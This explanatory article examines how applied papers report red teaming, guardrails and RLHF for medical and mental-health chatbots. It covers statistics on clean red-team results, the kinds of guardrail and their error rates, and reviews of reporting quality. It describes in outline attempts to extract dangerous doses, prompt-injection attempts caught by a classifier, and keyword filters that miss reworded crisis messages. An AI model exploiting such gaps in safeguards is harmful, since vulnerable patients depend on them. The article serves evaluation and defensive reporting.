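Suppose six people make 300 attempts to get a dangerous dose out of the surgery assistant, and all of them fail. It is tempting to report that the assistant fails less than 1% of the time. The reasoning would go like this. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

> 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. A true rate above 1% would make such a clean record even less likely, so 1% is roughly the 95% upper bound. For any number of attempts n, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

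The calculation is correct, but the bound applies only to the kind of attempts the team made. It would apply to patients' messages if the 300 messages were a random sample of what patients write, but red-teamers choose messages that are difficult for the assistant. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, shows that a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless one assumes some link between the test and that use. The assistant could resist all 300 attempts to extract a dangerous dose and still mishandle every patient with a swollen calf, and the test would not reveal this because nobody on the red team mentioned that symptom.

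If these attacks are harder to handle than ordinary messages, the failure rate among patients should be even lower than 1%. That may well be true for questions about doses, but it's a judgment about these particular attacks, and the team would have to argue for it.

The attempts also have to be independent. Red-teamers usually learn from each failure and adjust the next attempt, and Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial however many messages it contains. If each of the six people made 50 attempts this way, the team has run six trials at most. The upper bound is then 39%, and it applies to the chance that another such person would succeed.

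Kaur suggests that a better way to give a clean result some weight is to test the same red team on a system known to be unsafe. The surgery team could have its attackers try to break a version with the safety instructions removed. Suppose such attackers break 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones. Their failure to break the team's assistant then cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they instead break 85% of acceptable assistants, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

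A successful attack needs much less interpretation. If the assistant recommends ten times the right dose even once, and others can reproduce the result, the assistant can make that error, however odd the question was. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof", which doesn't need a success rate.

### Where the label stretches thin

Suppose two authors type a dozen awkward questions into their own assistant, see nothing alarming, and write that it "was red-teamed". If they were really trying to break it, their test meets the loose definition, though Sinha and colleagues would want a realistic adversary. The authors are badly placed to find surprises because they wrote the system prompt and will tend to ask about dangers they had already thought of. Even if their questions were a random sample of patients' messages, 12 clean answers would be compatible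 with a failure rate as high as 22%. The paper would be clearer if it said that they typed in twelve awkward questions.

Other authors run a public benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that somebody else wrote. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this isn't red teaming, because a benchmark measures harms that people already had in mind, while a red team can discover new ones. Not everyone agrees, and the 2024 survey includes several papers that built benchmarks. But the questions may have little to do with the assistant's work. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found the benchmark questions more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The big advantage of a benchmark is that anyone with access to the same version can run the same questions again, but readers can't do that if a paper calls the test red teaming and doesn't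 name the benchmark.

Open-ended exploration of a new model is harder to classify. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues noted that some early work that evaluators called red teaming mostly aimed to understand what the model could do. Such work is useful and may reveal a danger nobody had listed, but a lack of observed failures is weak evidence of safety if nobody tried to cause them.

Whether a test counts as red teaming depends on the tester's purpose, not the character she plays. Microsoft's red team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into trouble by accident. So a nurse who poses as a tired patient and leaves out a symptom is red-teaming if she wants to see whether the assistant asks about it, but exploring if she is only curious about what the assistant knows.

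### Keeping the prompts private

Red teams have a good reason to withhold their successful prompts, since other people could use them. That reason is strongest when the model is already public or the work concerns national security, and organisers did keep the specifics private in such cases. Releasing everything could also overwhelm readers.

In their 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues accept that releasing instructions word for word can be risky, but say that a team can describe them along the thirteen dimensions without publishing the text. The surgery team could say that its instructions ran to one page, named dangerous doses as the target, defined "dangerous" and gave two examples. These details seem unlikely to help an attacker.

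They claim that such a description gives readers the context they need to compare exercises, but that is probably too hopeful. In their own simulation, the choice of source document still changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.16 after controlling for length, examples, definitions and level of detail. The other dimensions might explain the remaining effect, but some of it may come from wording that no summary captures. Anyone who wants to repeat the exercise needs the text, so a team should keep it and let an auditor read it in confidence. If even naming the weakness would help attackers, the team can fix it before publishing.

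Much of what red-teaming reports leave out has no good security justification. None of the six exercises in the 2024 survey came with a full account of its costs, though such an account would be of little use to an attacker. In a preliminary look at nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### What would make the claim checkable

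Feffer and colleagues ask every report to cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the team did about its findings, and what other evaluations the system had undergone. They also provide a much longer list of questions. Kaur offers a 22-entry template for teams that found no failures. An applied paper can manage with less. The table below lists the minimum on the left and fills it in for the surgery assistant on the right.

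| What to state | For the surgery assistant |
|---|---|
| Target and version | The whole assistant as patients would use it, March version; base model and date in the appendix |
| Harm sought | Any recommended dose above the limit in our discharge guidelines |
| Attackers, access and time | Four nurses and two security researchers, none of whom had built the assistant, spent 40 hours in total using the patients' chat window |
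| Instructions | One page, which named and defined the harm and gave two examples; auditors may read it |
| Attempts and successes | 31 of 600 attempts succeeded; each attempt was a new conversation, but people learned from their earlier ones |
| Judge | Two pharmacists read every reply and settled disagreements by discussion |
| What happened next | We changed the system prompt, and the same 600 attempts then succeeded 4 times; we did not look for other harms |

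These details let a reader find the weak point in the last row. The team had already seen those 600 attempts when it changed the system prompt, so it may have fixed those and little else. A fairer test would have the six attackers spend another day making new attempts on the revised version.

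## What "has guardrails" can mean

The word "guardrail" covers measures as different as one cautious sentence in the system prompt and a nurse who reads every reply before a patient sees it.

Definitions in the literature range just as widely. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) counts only a filter that checks or changes the model's output. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey, describes programmable, rule-based systems that stand between users and models. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes technical, procedural and ethical boundaries, from constraints on data to human oversight. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, include RLHF among existing approaches and call the technical conversation fragmented. In *A guide to prompt design*, for people who run healthcare simulations,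 "safety guardrails" are things the user does, such as choosing a suitable model and checking its answers. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, note that researchers also use the word for government regulation.

Two papers can therefore both report that guardrails worked even though they tested entirely different things. Under the narrowest of these definitions, the surgery assistant from earlier sections has no guardrail, because its chest-pain classifier checks patients' messages but not the assistant's replies.

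### Seven measures and one swollen calf

Three days after knee surgery, a patient types, "My calf is swollen and sore, is that normal?" She may have a blood clot. Seven kinds of measure could affect what happens next.

The system prompt reaches the model along with her message and may include an instruction to send anyone with a possible emergency to the ward. The model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can produce quite different responses, and that a model may fail to apply an instruction when signs of risk build up over several messages.

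An input filter is a separate program that checks each message before it reaches the model, then passes it on, blocks it or redirects it. A filter that looks for chest pain will let through a message about calf pain. Filters also tend to miss problems in languages other than the main one and harms that are hard to categorize.

Builders can also restrict the assistant to approved sources. A search program finds relevant passages in a library, and the model writes its answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Here the search might return an accurate leaflet about normal swelling when this patient needs a different one. It also matters what the assistant does when the library has no good answer. In their review of mental-health chatbots, Olisaeloka and colleagues describe TeaBot, which could decline to answer when its confidence was low, and Ana, which used verified content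 when it had some but could still converse more freely.

With fixed rules for certain topics, the model doesn't write the reply. One therapy chatbot in the same review bypassed ChatGPT whenever it detected a high-risk topic and gave a scripted reply with crisis lines. Whoever writes the script knows exactly what users will read, but the rule fails if the program doesn't recognise the topic. The script may also not suit the user, as when a man mentions his brother's suicide and gets a helpline number when he wanted to talk about his brother.

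An output classifier examines the draft reply, so it can catch a dangerous dose however odd the question was. A calm, polite but wrong answer about the calf is harder to catch, because the classifier needs access to the hospital's policy and has to detect that the reply breaks it. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 specialised guard models on applying written safety policies. The models were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined new concepts, both of which are common in hospital guidelines.

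Human review can mean that someone reads every reply, only the flagged ones, or a sample at the end of the month. Clinicians supervised all the replies of the therapy chatbot Therabot and stepped in 13 times to correct it, for example when it gave medical advice. These corrections suggest that patients had already seen the replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could review every message in a service with many users.

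Finally, a usage policy might tell patients not to use the assistant in an emergency. This doesn't block or change the message. It works only if the patient has read the policy and already knows that a swollen calf may be an emergency, but she was using the assistant to find that out.

Each measure needs different details from the authors:

| Guardrail | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact wording, and which model and version received it |
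| Input filter | What it looks for, what happens to a flagged message, how often it misses and how often it flags by mistake |
| Approved sources | What the library contains, who approved it, and what the assistant does when it finds nothing |
| Fixed rules | Which topics they cover, what triggers them, and the script |
| Output classifier | The policy it applies, what replaces a blocked reply, how often it misses and how often it blocks by mistake |
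| Human review | Who reads what, whether they read it before the user does, and what they can change |
| Usage policy | What it forbids, when users see it, and whether anyone enforces it |

### A detector that catches 95% of crises

Error rates matter most for filters and classifiers, and they are easy to misread. In an invented example, a detector catches 95% of messages from people in crisis and wrongly flags 2% of all other messages. One message in 500 comes from someone in crisis.

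Of 100,000 messages, 200 are crises. The detector catches 190 of them and misses 10. It also flags 2% of the other 99,800, which makes 1,996 false alarms. Of its 2,186 alerts, 190 (8.7%) are real.

The same detector could be sensible in one product and unworkable in another, depending on what an alert does. If a nurse spends two minutes on each alert, she will need about 73 hours to review them all, including 67 hours on false alarms, and she may well start to skim. If an alert only shows a helpline number, false alarms do much less harm, although people who see the number every time they mention a bad day may stop noticing it.

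The share of real alerts also depends heavily on who is writing:

| Situation | Crises missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 1,996 | 8.7% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 10 | 200 | 49% |
| One message in 50 is a crisis | 100 | 1,960 | 49% |

A team that tested the detector in a psychiatric clinic, where crises are common, could truthfully report that half its alerts were real. A school that bought it on that basis would find that a much smaller share were real, because crises are rarer among its students.

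Overall accuracy is a worse guide still. This detector classifies 98.0% of messages correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.8%.

Readers also need to know how many crises the test included. "We added a crisis guardrail" gives neither that number nor the detection rate. A team that caught 19 out of 20 crises can report a 95% detection rate, but the usual 95% confidence interval for that result extends down to about 75%. At 75%, the detector would miss 50 of the 200 crises.

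### Generative Woebot and two HopeBots

Few mental-health papers describe their guardrails as fully as *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports a two-week randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot that takes people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The research team all came from the company that made Woebot. Half of the 160 adults in the trial used a rules-based version, and the others used one that also had a language model.

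Their definition of guardrails is loose ("the steps taken to ensure safe engagement"), but they list the steps. A classifier checked every message for concerning language. Flagged messages never went to the language model, and the user could open a list of helplines. A second classifier caught off-topic messages, including gibberish and attempts to give the chatbot new instructions. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the model, filtered both prompts and replies for categories such as hate and self-harm. A last check looked for formatting errors and banned words.

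Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no violations. Afterwards, two members of the study team read all 2,207 replies the model generated. None failed, and the abstract reports that the guardrails were "100% successful".

That figure covers advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. When someone said they were hungover, Woebot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories", and the reply passed. Three replies in Spanish to one user also passed, though the paper's discussion of limitations calls them a "guardrail break".

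Because the replies went to real users, the earlier rule for clean records is more useful here than it was for red teaming. If the replies were independent, no failures in 2,207 would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.14%. But they went to only 81 people, and the Spanish replies show how one user can produce a cluster. Counting by user, no failures among 81 people is compatible with up to 3.6% of similar users encountering one.

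The 100% figure also leaves out the crisis classifier. The classifier flagged at least one message from about a quarter of the people using the generative version, but Campellone and colleagues don't report how many of those flags were right or how many crises it missed. They defined concerning language as "clear intent" to harm oneself or others, or recent action, so "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" might not have counted. The trial probably contained few crises, because it excluded people who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year.

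One layer is hard to confirm even from the trial paper. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, Woebot retrieved answers from a curated library and used the language model only to fill gaps. The trial paper doesn't list this among its guardrails, and the only trace of it is a figure caption that spells out abbreviations for a content management system and frequently asked questions. The reviewers may have had more information, but they also name Ada-002 as the model that Woebot was built on, whereas in the trial paper Ada-002 only sorted messages into on-topic and off-topic.

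The first HopeBot, from 2024, had no guardrails beyond its prompts, and its developers tested it on ten simulated users. This version responded to suicidal messages with generic reassurance.

These two studies can't show that layers work and prompts don't, because they tested different things. HopeBot's developers sent it suicidal messages, but Campellone and colleagues report no such test of Woebot, and a chatbot that nobody tests on suicidal messages will have no visible failures on them. Olisaeloka and colleagues lean toward the view that layers work better, since the most visible failures in their review came from chatbots that relied mainly on prompts. They may be right, because a prompt has no backup if it fails.

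HopeBot also changed. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a version that used GPT-4o, retrieved passages from therapy transcripts, a therapists' guide and helpline directories, and screened 132 adults in the UK and China. *Supplementary Material 1* describes its safety measures. Certain keywords interrupted the session and brought up a scripted message with local services. The keywords are a real addition, but a list that catches "kill myself" can easily miss "they'd all be better off without me". Anyone who cites "HopeBot's guardrails" without a date could mean either version.

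### A tutor that won't give the answer

In education, "guardrails" can mean something else. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two maths tutors at a high school in Turkey. They were concerned that students would copy answers and learn nothing.

Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with books and notes only, with GPT Base, or with GPT Tutor. Both tutors ran on GPT-4 and used the same chat window. GPT Base had a short prompt containing the problem and a request to help. GPT Tutor's prompt also included the correct solution, common mistakes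 and hints from teachers, and instructions to ask for the student's work first and never give the full solution.

| Average mark, out of 1 | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (no clear difference) |

The guardrails seem to have removed most or all of the harm, but GPT Tutor showed no sign of helping students learn more than their books did. Its exam result is compatible with anything from about 9% worse to 7% better. Students who used it overestimated how well they did on the exam.

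All of these guardrails were text in a prompt, the kind of measure that did so badly in the first HopeBot. A prompt that works nine times out of ten may be good enough to stop most copying, but one failure in ten is unacceptable on a crisis line. So the type of guardrail doesn't determine how good it is. The evidence here is persuasive because the researchers measured the outcome they cared about, in a randomised comparison with a tutor that lacked the guardrails.

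The results don't show which part of GPT Tutor's prompt made the difference. GPT Base got the practice problems right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer, so including the solutions in GPT Tutor's prompt removed many errors. The prompt also discouraged copying by banning full solutions. Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main problem. When GPT Base made logical errors on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem, but the errors had no clear effect on the matching exam question. If students had studied the wrong method, they would probably have repeated it on the exam.

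The paper's title would be vague by itself, but the paper explains what it means by guardrails and prints an example of each prompt in full. The GPT Tutor example contains a mistake. It describes the student as learning about conditional propositions, a topic in logic, but gives a problem about the equation of a line. The mistake may not have mattered, but readers couldn't have found it if the paper had only mentioned "pedagogical guardrails".

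### Is a broad word useful?

There is a good case for keeping the term broad. *Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (2024), which draws on a systematic literature review, criticises work that concentrates on a single layer, because nothing else is there to stop a risk that gets past it. It borrows the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which every slice has holes but a stack can stop most risks if the holes are in different places. A hospital that thinks this way will ask what happens when the classifier misses a message, and having one word for the whole stack makes that easier to discuss.

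The picture depends on the holes being in different places. If a second crisis detector also missed 5% of crises, and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, it would cut the 10 misses in the example to an average of 0.5 but nearly double the false alarms, to about 3,950. If the developers trained both detectors on the same transcripts, they would probably miss many of the same oddly worded messages, and the number of misses might stay close to 10. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing Woebot's layers one at a time to find out what each contributes. Until someone does that, readers can infer little about protection from the number of layers.

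Some of the unease is about the metaphor. *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026), from the British digital agency dxw, reports a staff debate over whether the word helps clients or gives them a false sense of security. One objection was that a failed roadside barrier usually shows visible damage. When an AI guardrail misses a crisis message, the team will find out only if someone checks. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in IBM's *What are AI guardrails?*, also compare guardrails to highway barriers, which they say "don't slow the car down", but a detector with 2,000 false alarms does slow things down.

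More layers can't make the stack perfect in general, either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A list of banned words meets that condition, but a ban on programs that would run forever doesn't, because no algorithm can identify all of them. For a policy like that, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem counts against any promise that guardrails in general will stop everything harmful and let everything else through. It shouldn't stop anyone from building a guardrail, since it gives no error rate for any real one and real models have length limits.

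The broad sense is fine as a heading. The trouble starts when a paper has the heading and nothing under it.

### The least to report about a guardrail

For each measure that a paper relies on, the authors should state:

- where it acts, what triggers it and what happens then;
- whether they built it or the supplier did, and which version they used;
- how many harmful cases it caught and missed, how many harmless ones it stopped, and where the test cases came from, or else that they didn't test it.

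Much of this can go in an appendix. In its main text, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* summarises its instructions to the model as emphasising emotional safety and avoiding diagnosis, and it leaves the details of its safety classifier to a supplement. This is reasonable if the supplement includes the wording and the counts. A team may need to keep its list of trigger words private, but it can still publish the counts.

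For the surgery assistant, the authors could write:

> "A classifier we trained reads each message before the assistant does. If it detects chest pain, the patient sees a fixed instruction to call an ambulance, and the message goes to the nurse on duty. No nurse is on duty between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The classifier caught 96 of 100 chest-pain messages that our nurses wrote, and wrongly stopped 11 of 400 messages from real patients. The system prompt, printed in the appendix with the model's version, also instructs the assistant to refer possible emergencies to the ward, but we have not tested how often the assistant does so."

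A surgeon can infer from this that the only protection for a patient with a swollen calf is an untested line in the prompt.

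## What reviews of applied studies have found

Researchers could measure directly how applied authors use these terms by taking a defined sample, such as every applied paper that 20 journals published in 2025, and searching the full texts for "RLHF", "red-teamed", "guardrails" and close synonyms. For each mention, they would note who did the work and whether the paper gave enough detail for an outsider to check it. They could then calculate the share of papers that use each term and the share of those that specify it.

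No one seems to have counted the applied papers that invoke RLHF, red teaming or guardrails without specifying them, at least in medicine. Such a count would be laborious but feasible. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a two-author review of red-teaming research, searched an archive of 108,285 papers on language processing and the papers of two AI conferences, then narrowed 433 candidates down to 76. It screened by abstract, which works for papers about red teaming but would miss the kind of applied paper at issue here, one that mentions red teaming once in its methods section.

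Reviewers in health care have counted how often authors describe their safeguards, print their prompts, name the version of the model or look for harm. These counts are indirect evidence of whether papers specify the RLHF, red teaming or guardrails they mention, and some are more relevant than others.

### Guardrails in 38 papers

The review that comes closest to providing the missing count is about guardrails. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 38 studies of chatbots for conditions such as diabetes, obesity, high blood pressure and heart failure. Half of the studies had patients, clinicians or other people assess the chatbot, and the rest were mostly technical tests and prototypes. For each feature, two reviewers judged whether a paper gave enough detail to replicate it, only mentioned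 it or described it in general terms, or left it out.

| Feature | Enough detail to replicate | Mentioned in general terms | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, refusal rules or human oversight | 16 | 7 | 15 |
| Prompts | 13 | 18 | 7 |
| Handling of earlier messages and retrieved material | 21 | 0 | 17 |
| Model and version | 33 | 5 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that 42% of studies fully reported their safety mechanisms. That figure is 16 of all 38 papers, including 15 that reported no mechanism. Those 15 studies may have had poor safeguards, but they didn't make vague claims about them. Of the 23 papers that mention a mechanism, 16 (70%) describe it in enough detail to replicate. Only the other seven resemble "has guardrails" in the sample sentence.

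The 70% is probably too high, though. According to the reviewers' lists, only five of the 16 papers also fully reported their prompts. If a chatbot's instructions were among its guardrails, as they often are, the other 11 papers omit part of what a reader would need. One of the 16 describes a health coach without naming the language model it ran on, so nobody could rebuild that system, however clear its safety rules are.

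The rating also covers only description, so a team could get full marks for explaining a crisis filter it never tested. Zhao and colleagues found that almost none of the studies reported systematic monitoring for harm or near misses.

### RLHF and red teaming in the reviews

The counts for RLHF are smaller and less reliable. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* and reported that three used RLHF. The three studies listed in their table are all different from the three named in their text.

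The reference numbers were most likely mixed up. The reviewers also write in the text that three studies used ChatGLM and three used Qwen, both Chinese models. Those totals match the table, but again most of the studies cited are the wrong ones. So the total of three for RLHF may well be right, and the table probably lists the right studies. But anyone who follows the text's citations to find out how those teams collected their preference data will reach papers that the table doesn't list as using RLHF. The reviewers describe the RLHF in one sentence, without explaining who the raters were or what they compared.

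A reader can't safely add this count to the one from the mental-health review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, because that review classed users' corrections of a chatbot's guesses as RLHF. The two reviews also overlap, since both include Psy-LLM, a Chinese counselling system. Reviewers who want to count RLHF would have to check each paper for comparisons and a reward model, because neither the papers' labels nor other reviewers' labels are reliable.

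*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* reports that seven of its included studies featured red teaming. One, which it describes in some detail, was a large exercise in which Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on medical questions. About 20% of the responses contained inappropriate content, and about half of those, or roughly one response in ten overall, contained hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. Indirect questions in an assertive tone were especially likely to produce hallucinations, so ordinary patients might see a different rate.

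The hallucination review lists red teaming among the ways to reduce hallucinations, which is a small stretch that could mislead people. Red teaming finds errors, but someone has to use the results to change the system. Chang and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT went wrong, and ChatGPT was no more accurate after the test than before. An applied author who relied on the review could write that red teaming had made an assistant more truthful when the team had only measured how untruthful it was.

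### Which system did they test?

Every claim about an assistant's training or testing depends on knowing which assistant was used. The most careful evidence on this comes from randomised trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of 73 medical trials with 24,150 participants. All but one of the reports concerned a language model. The review compared each report with the 14 items of CONSORT-AI, a 2020 reporting guideline for trials of AI.

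| What the item asks for | Reports that gave it in full |
|---|---|
| What the system produces | 94.6% |
| Whether and how others can get access to the system or its code | 41.9% |
| Performance errors and how the team found them, or why it didn't look | 36.5% |
| How the system fitted into the trial setting | 28.4% |
| Version of the algorithm | 23.0% |
| How the team acquired and selected the input | 12.2% |
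| How the team handled poor or missing input | 0% |

These percentages are low partly because the scoring was strict. The reviewers broke each item into questions and counted the item as reported only if a report answered every question that applied. For the version item, researchers had to name the version, say whether earlier supporting studies had used the same one, and say whether it changed during the trial. A team that named the exact version but didn't say whether it had changed would get a partial score, which doesn't count toward the 23.0%.

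When an item counts as fully reported only if a paper answers all of its questions, items with many questions will score badly even when authors are fairly thorough. If a team has an 80% chance of answering each question, independently of the others, it will fully report a one-question item 80% of the time but a four-question item only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

The reviewers checked how much the strict rule mattered by calculating the average share of questions answered in each report. By this measure, the figure for the acquisition and selection of input rose from 12.2% to 46.2%, and the figure for how people and the AI interacted when entering the input rose from 33.8% to 68.7%. Many authors had evidently given some of the information. The figure for poor or missing input rose only from zero to 5.3%, so the strict rule can't explain the lack of reporting on that item.

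The item itself may explain some of this, because CONSORT-AI was written with data such as medical scans in mind. It's fairly easy to say what a bad scan is and what the team did with it. The item is harder to apply to a patient who types "it's gone a funny colour", because the message is vague rather than corrupted. Even so, a surgeon would want to know whether the assistant asks which part of the leg has changed colour or just guesses. Ko and colleagues argue that authors can at least state which inputs the system should not receive and what happened when it received them.

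The strict rule also explains why Zhao and colleagues rated 87% of the papers they reviewed as fully reporting the model and its version, while Ko and colleagues gave that rating to only 23.0% of theirs. Zhao and colleagues' table lists many of the systems simply as "GPT-4". Ko and colleagues count that as partial reporting, because OpenAI has released several models under that name and they perform differently. The gap therefore has more to do with the two scoring rules than with heart-disease researchers being more careful than trialists.

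Even reporting the exact model version may not be enough. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o emergency cases while varying its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. When examination findings were included, its leading diagnosis was correct every time at temperature 0 but 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of work in radiology, likewise points out that a model can answer the same question differently each time.

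### The missing prompts

The reviews agree most closely that studies often don't report their prompts in full. Only 20 of the 74 trial reports (27%) gave the system prompt, and Zhao and colleagues found full prompts in 34% of the papers they reviewed. Of the eight studies covered in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, five gave only some details of their prompts and three gave none. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that the 23 kidney medicine studies it covers often omitted their prompting strategies.

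The 27% needs adjusting because half of the trial reports were about off-the-shelf products such as ChatGPT, and some of those teams may have written no system prompt (the model's standing instructions). The 32 reports in which researchers had customised a model for medical use give a fairer figure. Ko and colleagues' lists of studies show that 14 of these (44%) gave the system prompt.

Omitting the system prompt matters more than most omissions because, when an applied team says its assistant has guardrails, the prompt may be the only one the team wrote itself, as it was for the first HopeBot. The prompt would fit on a page of an appendix. A company might want to keep the wording from competitors or attackers, but a hospital team testing a set of instructions to ChatGPT seldom has such a strong reason to withhold it.

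Reports of trials with patients also tended to give less detail about how people were supposed to use the answers. All 23 reports of systems for clinicians fully explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only 6 of the 38 reports of systems for patients and other lay people did. Some of that difference may arise because clinical decisions are easier to describe than what a patient does at home after reading a reply. But patients are less able than nurses to recognise a dangerous answer, so readers need more detail about the trials with patients.

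### Safeguards in 21 mental-health chatbots

The review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, used in earlier sections for individual cases such as HopeBot and Therabot, also gives totals for all 21 purpose-built mental-health chatbots it covers, from studies in 11 countries. The reviewers searched seven databases and search engines, most recently in July 2025.

The most common technical safeguard was fine-tuning, used in 12 of the 21 studies. Nine reported prompt engineering, which here means writing instructions that set the chatbot's role, tone or limits. Only two formally monitored for adverse events, the medical term for harm or other unwelcome developments during a study, and none defined what would count as one for a chatbot. The reviewers conclude that most systems relied on "minimal or poorly specified safeguards".

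That conclusion is a judgement, since the reviewers, unlike Ko and colleagues, did not score the papers against a fixed rule. The review's sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because it excluded studies with no safety-relevant information.

Counting fine-tuning as a safeguard is generous too. One team fine-tuned its model on 7,000 lines of therapy transcripts, another on 80 annotated counselling cases, and two relied on scraped or synthetic data. Such training may well make a chatbot sound more like a therapist, but a team has to test whether it also makes the chatbot safer. If fine-tuning and prompts didn't count, far fewer chatbots would have a technical safeguard.

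Because adverse events were not defined, even the two teams that monitored for them produced counts that can't show which chatbot was safer. Woebot's four recorded instances of undesired behaviour included a user's message about a hangover, whereas Therabot's 13 were all corrections of the chatbot's own mistakes.

Olisaeloka and colleagues also found that the accuracy of crisis detectors was largely unexplored or unreported before people used them. Several studies had no way to identify a crisis.

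Cho and colleagues found even less in their 20 studies of counselling chatbots. Three briefly mentioned possible harms, and none systematically checked how the model behaved with high-risk users. Six released code or pretrained models, and four shared any of their data. The review contradicts itself slightly. It says in one place that no study documented a way to reduce hallucinations or unintended outputs, and in another that some described refusal strategies or rules to prevent harmful outputs. Cho and colleagues may have meant that no study documented such measures properly.

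### Counting human oversight

Reviews report high rates of "human oversight", mainly because the category is so wide. Of the 28 studies covered in *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer*, 26 reported human involvement in the system's design, operation or evaluation. This definition treats a doctor who marked some test answers the same as one who reads every reply before a patient sees it. Only six of the studies explicitly addressed information security or data privacy.

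*Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of AI agents that give psychological support to people with cancer, handles the same problem better. It found some form of oversight in 15 of 24 reports, but notes that clinicians did not necessarily monitor all 15 systems, because the category also includes help with development and checks on the content.

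The same review found that papers reported ordinary research-ethics procedures more often than they explained how the system would escalate a crisis or whether users knew they were talking to an AI. The review suggests that universities and hospitals already have established routines for ethics and privacy, while safeguards for open-ended chatbots are newer and less standardised. If so, researchers report what their institutions already make them consider, and they leave out crisis handling partly because nobody asked them about it.

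### What researchers choose to measure

The reviews so far mostly concern descriptions. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers produce evidence about safety. They sorted 247 evaluations into 11 categories from Japanese government guidance on AI. Accuracy was the most common, with 143 studies. Control of harmful information had 23, privacy had two and security had none.

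The zero for security suggests, but doesn't prove, that red teaming is rare in this literature, or at least the kind in which someone tries to break into the system or get private data out of it. Studies had to report a quantitative result, so a team that probed its chatbot for weaknesses but described them only in words would have been left out.

Some of the categories are also odd. Matsuoka and colleagues assigned studies to them by key terms, with help from a language model. The terms for "fairness and inclusiveness" included "bias" and "fair" but also "concise" and "comprehensive", so a study that rated ChatGPT's answers for brevity could count as an evaluation of fairness. The 93 studies in this category are therefore hard to interpret. The reviewers report that 98.9% of the assignments were consistent with the type of measurement, but this was an automated check of the scheme against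 itself, and no person independently recoded a sample. Better coding would probably still show the large gap between accuracy and harm, though the exact numbers might change.

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a review of systems that look up documents before answering, found a higher rate of safety testing, with 45 studies (28.7%) including a formal safety evaluation. Researchers used "safety" to mean very different things, including whether a system recommended unsuitable drugs, blocked harmful content or correctly judged the risk of suicide, so two systems could both pass a safety evaluation after entirely different tests.

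The same review found that researchers often leave out details readers need to tell whether a test is any good. Of the 41 studies that used a language model to judge answers, only 15 reported any measure to control the model's biases. Of the 94 studies that used human judges, only 26 reported how much the judges agreed.

### Missing from the paper, or never done?

A team may have done careful work without reporting it. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that commercial developers may use safety measures they don't describe in journals, and their sample includes few commercial systems. Matsuoka and colleagues say their findings show gaps in reporting but do not demonstrate poor performance.

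Suppliers often update products like ChatGPT without publishing what changed, so researchers who used the website may be unable to report which version answered their questions. They can still give the dates and say that they used the website.

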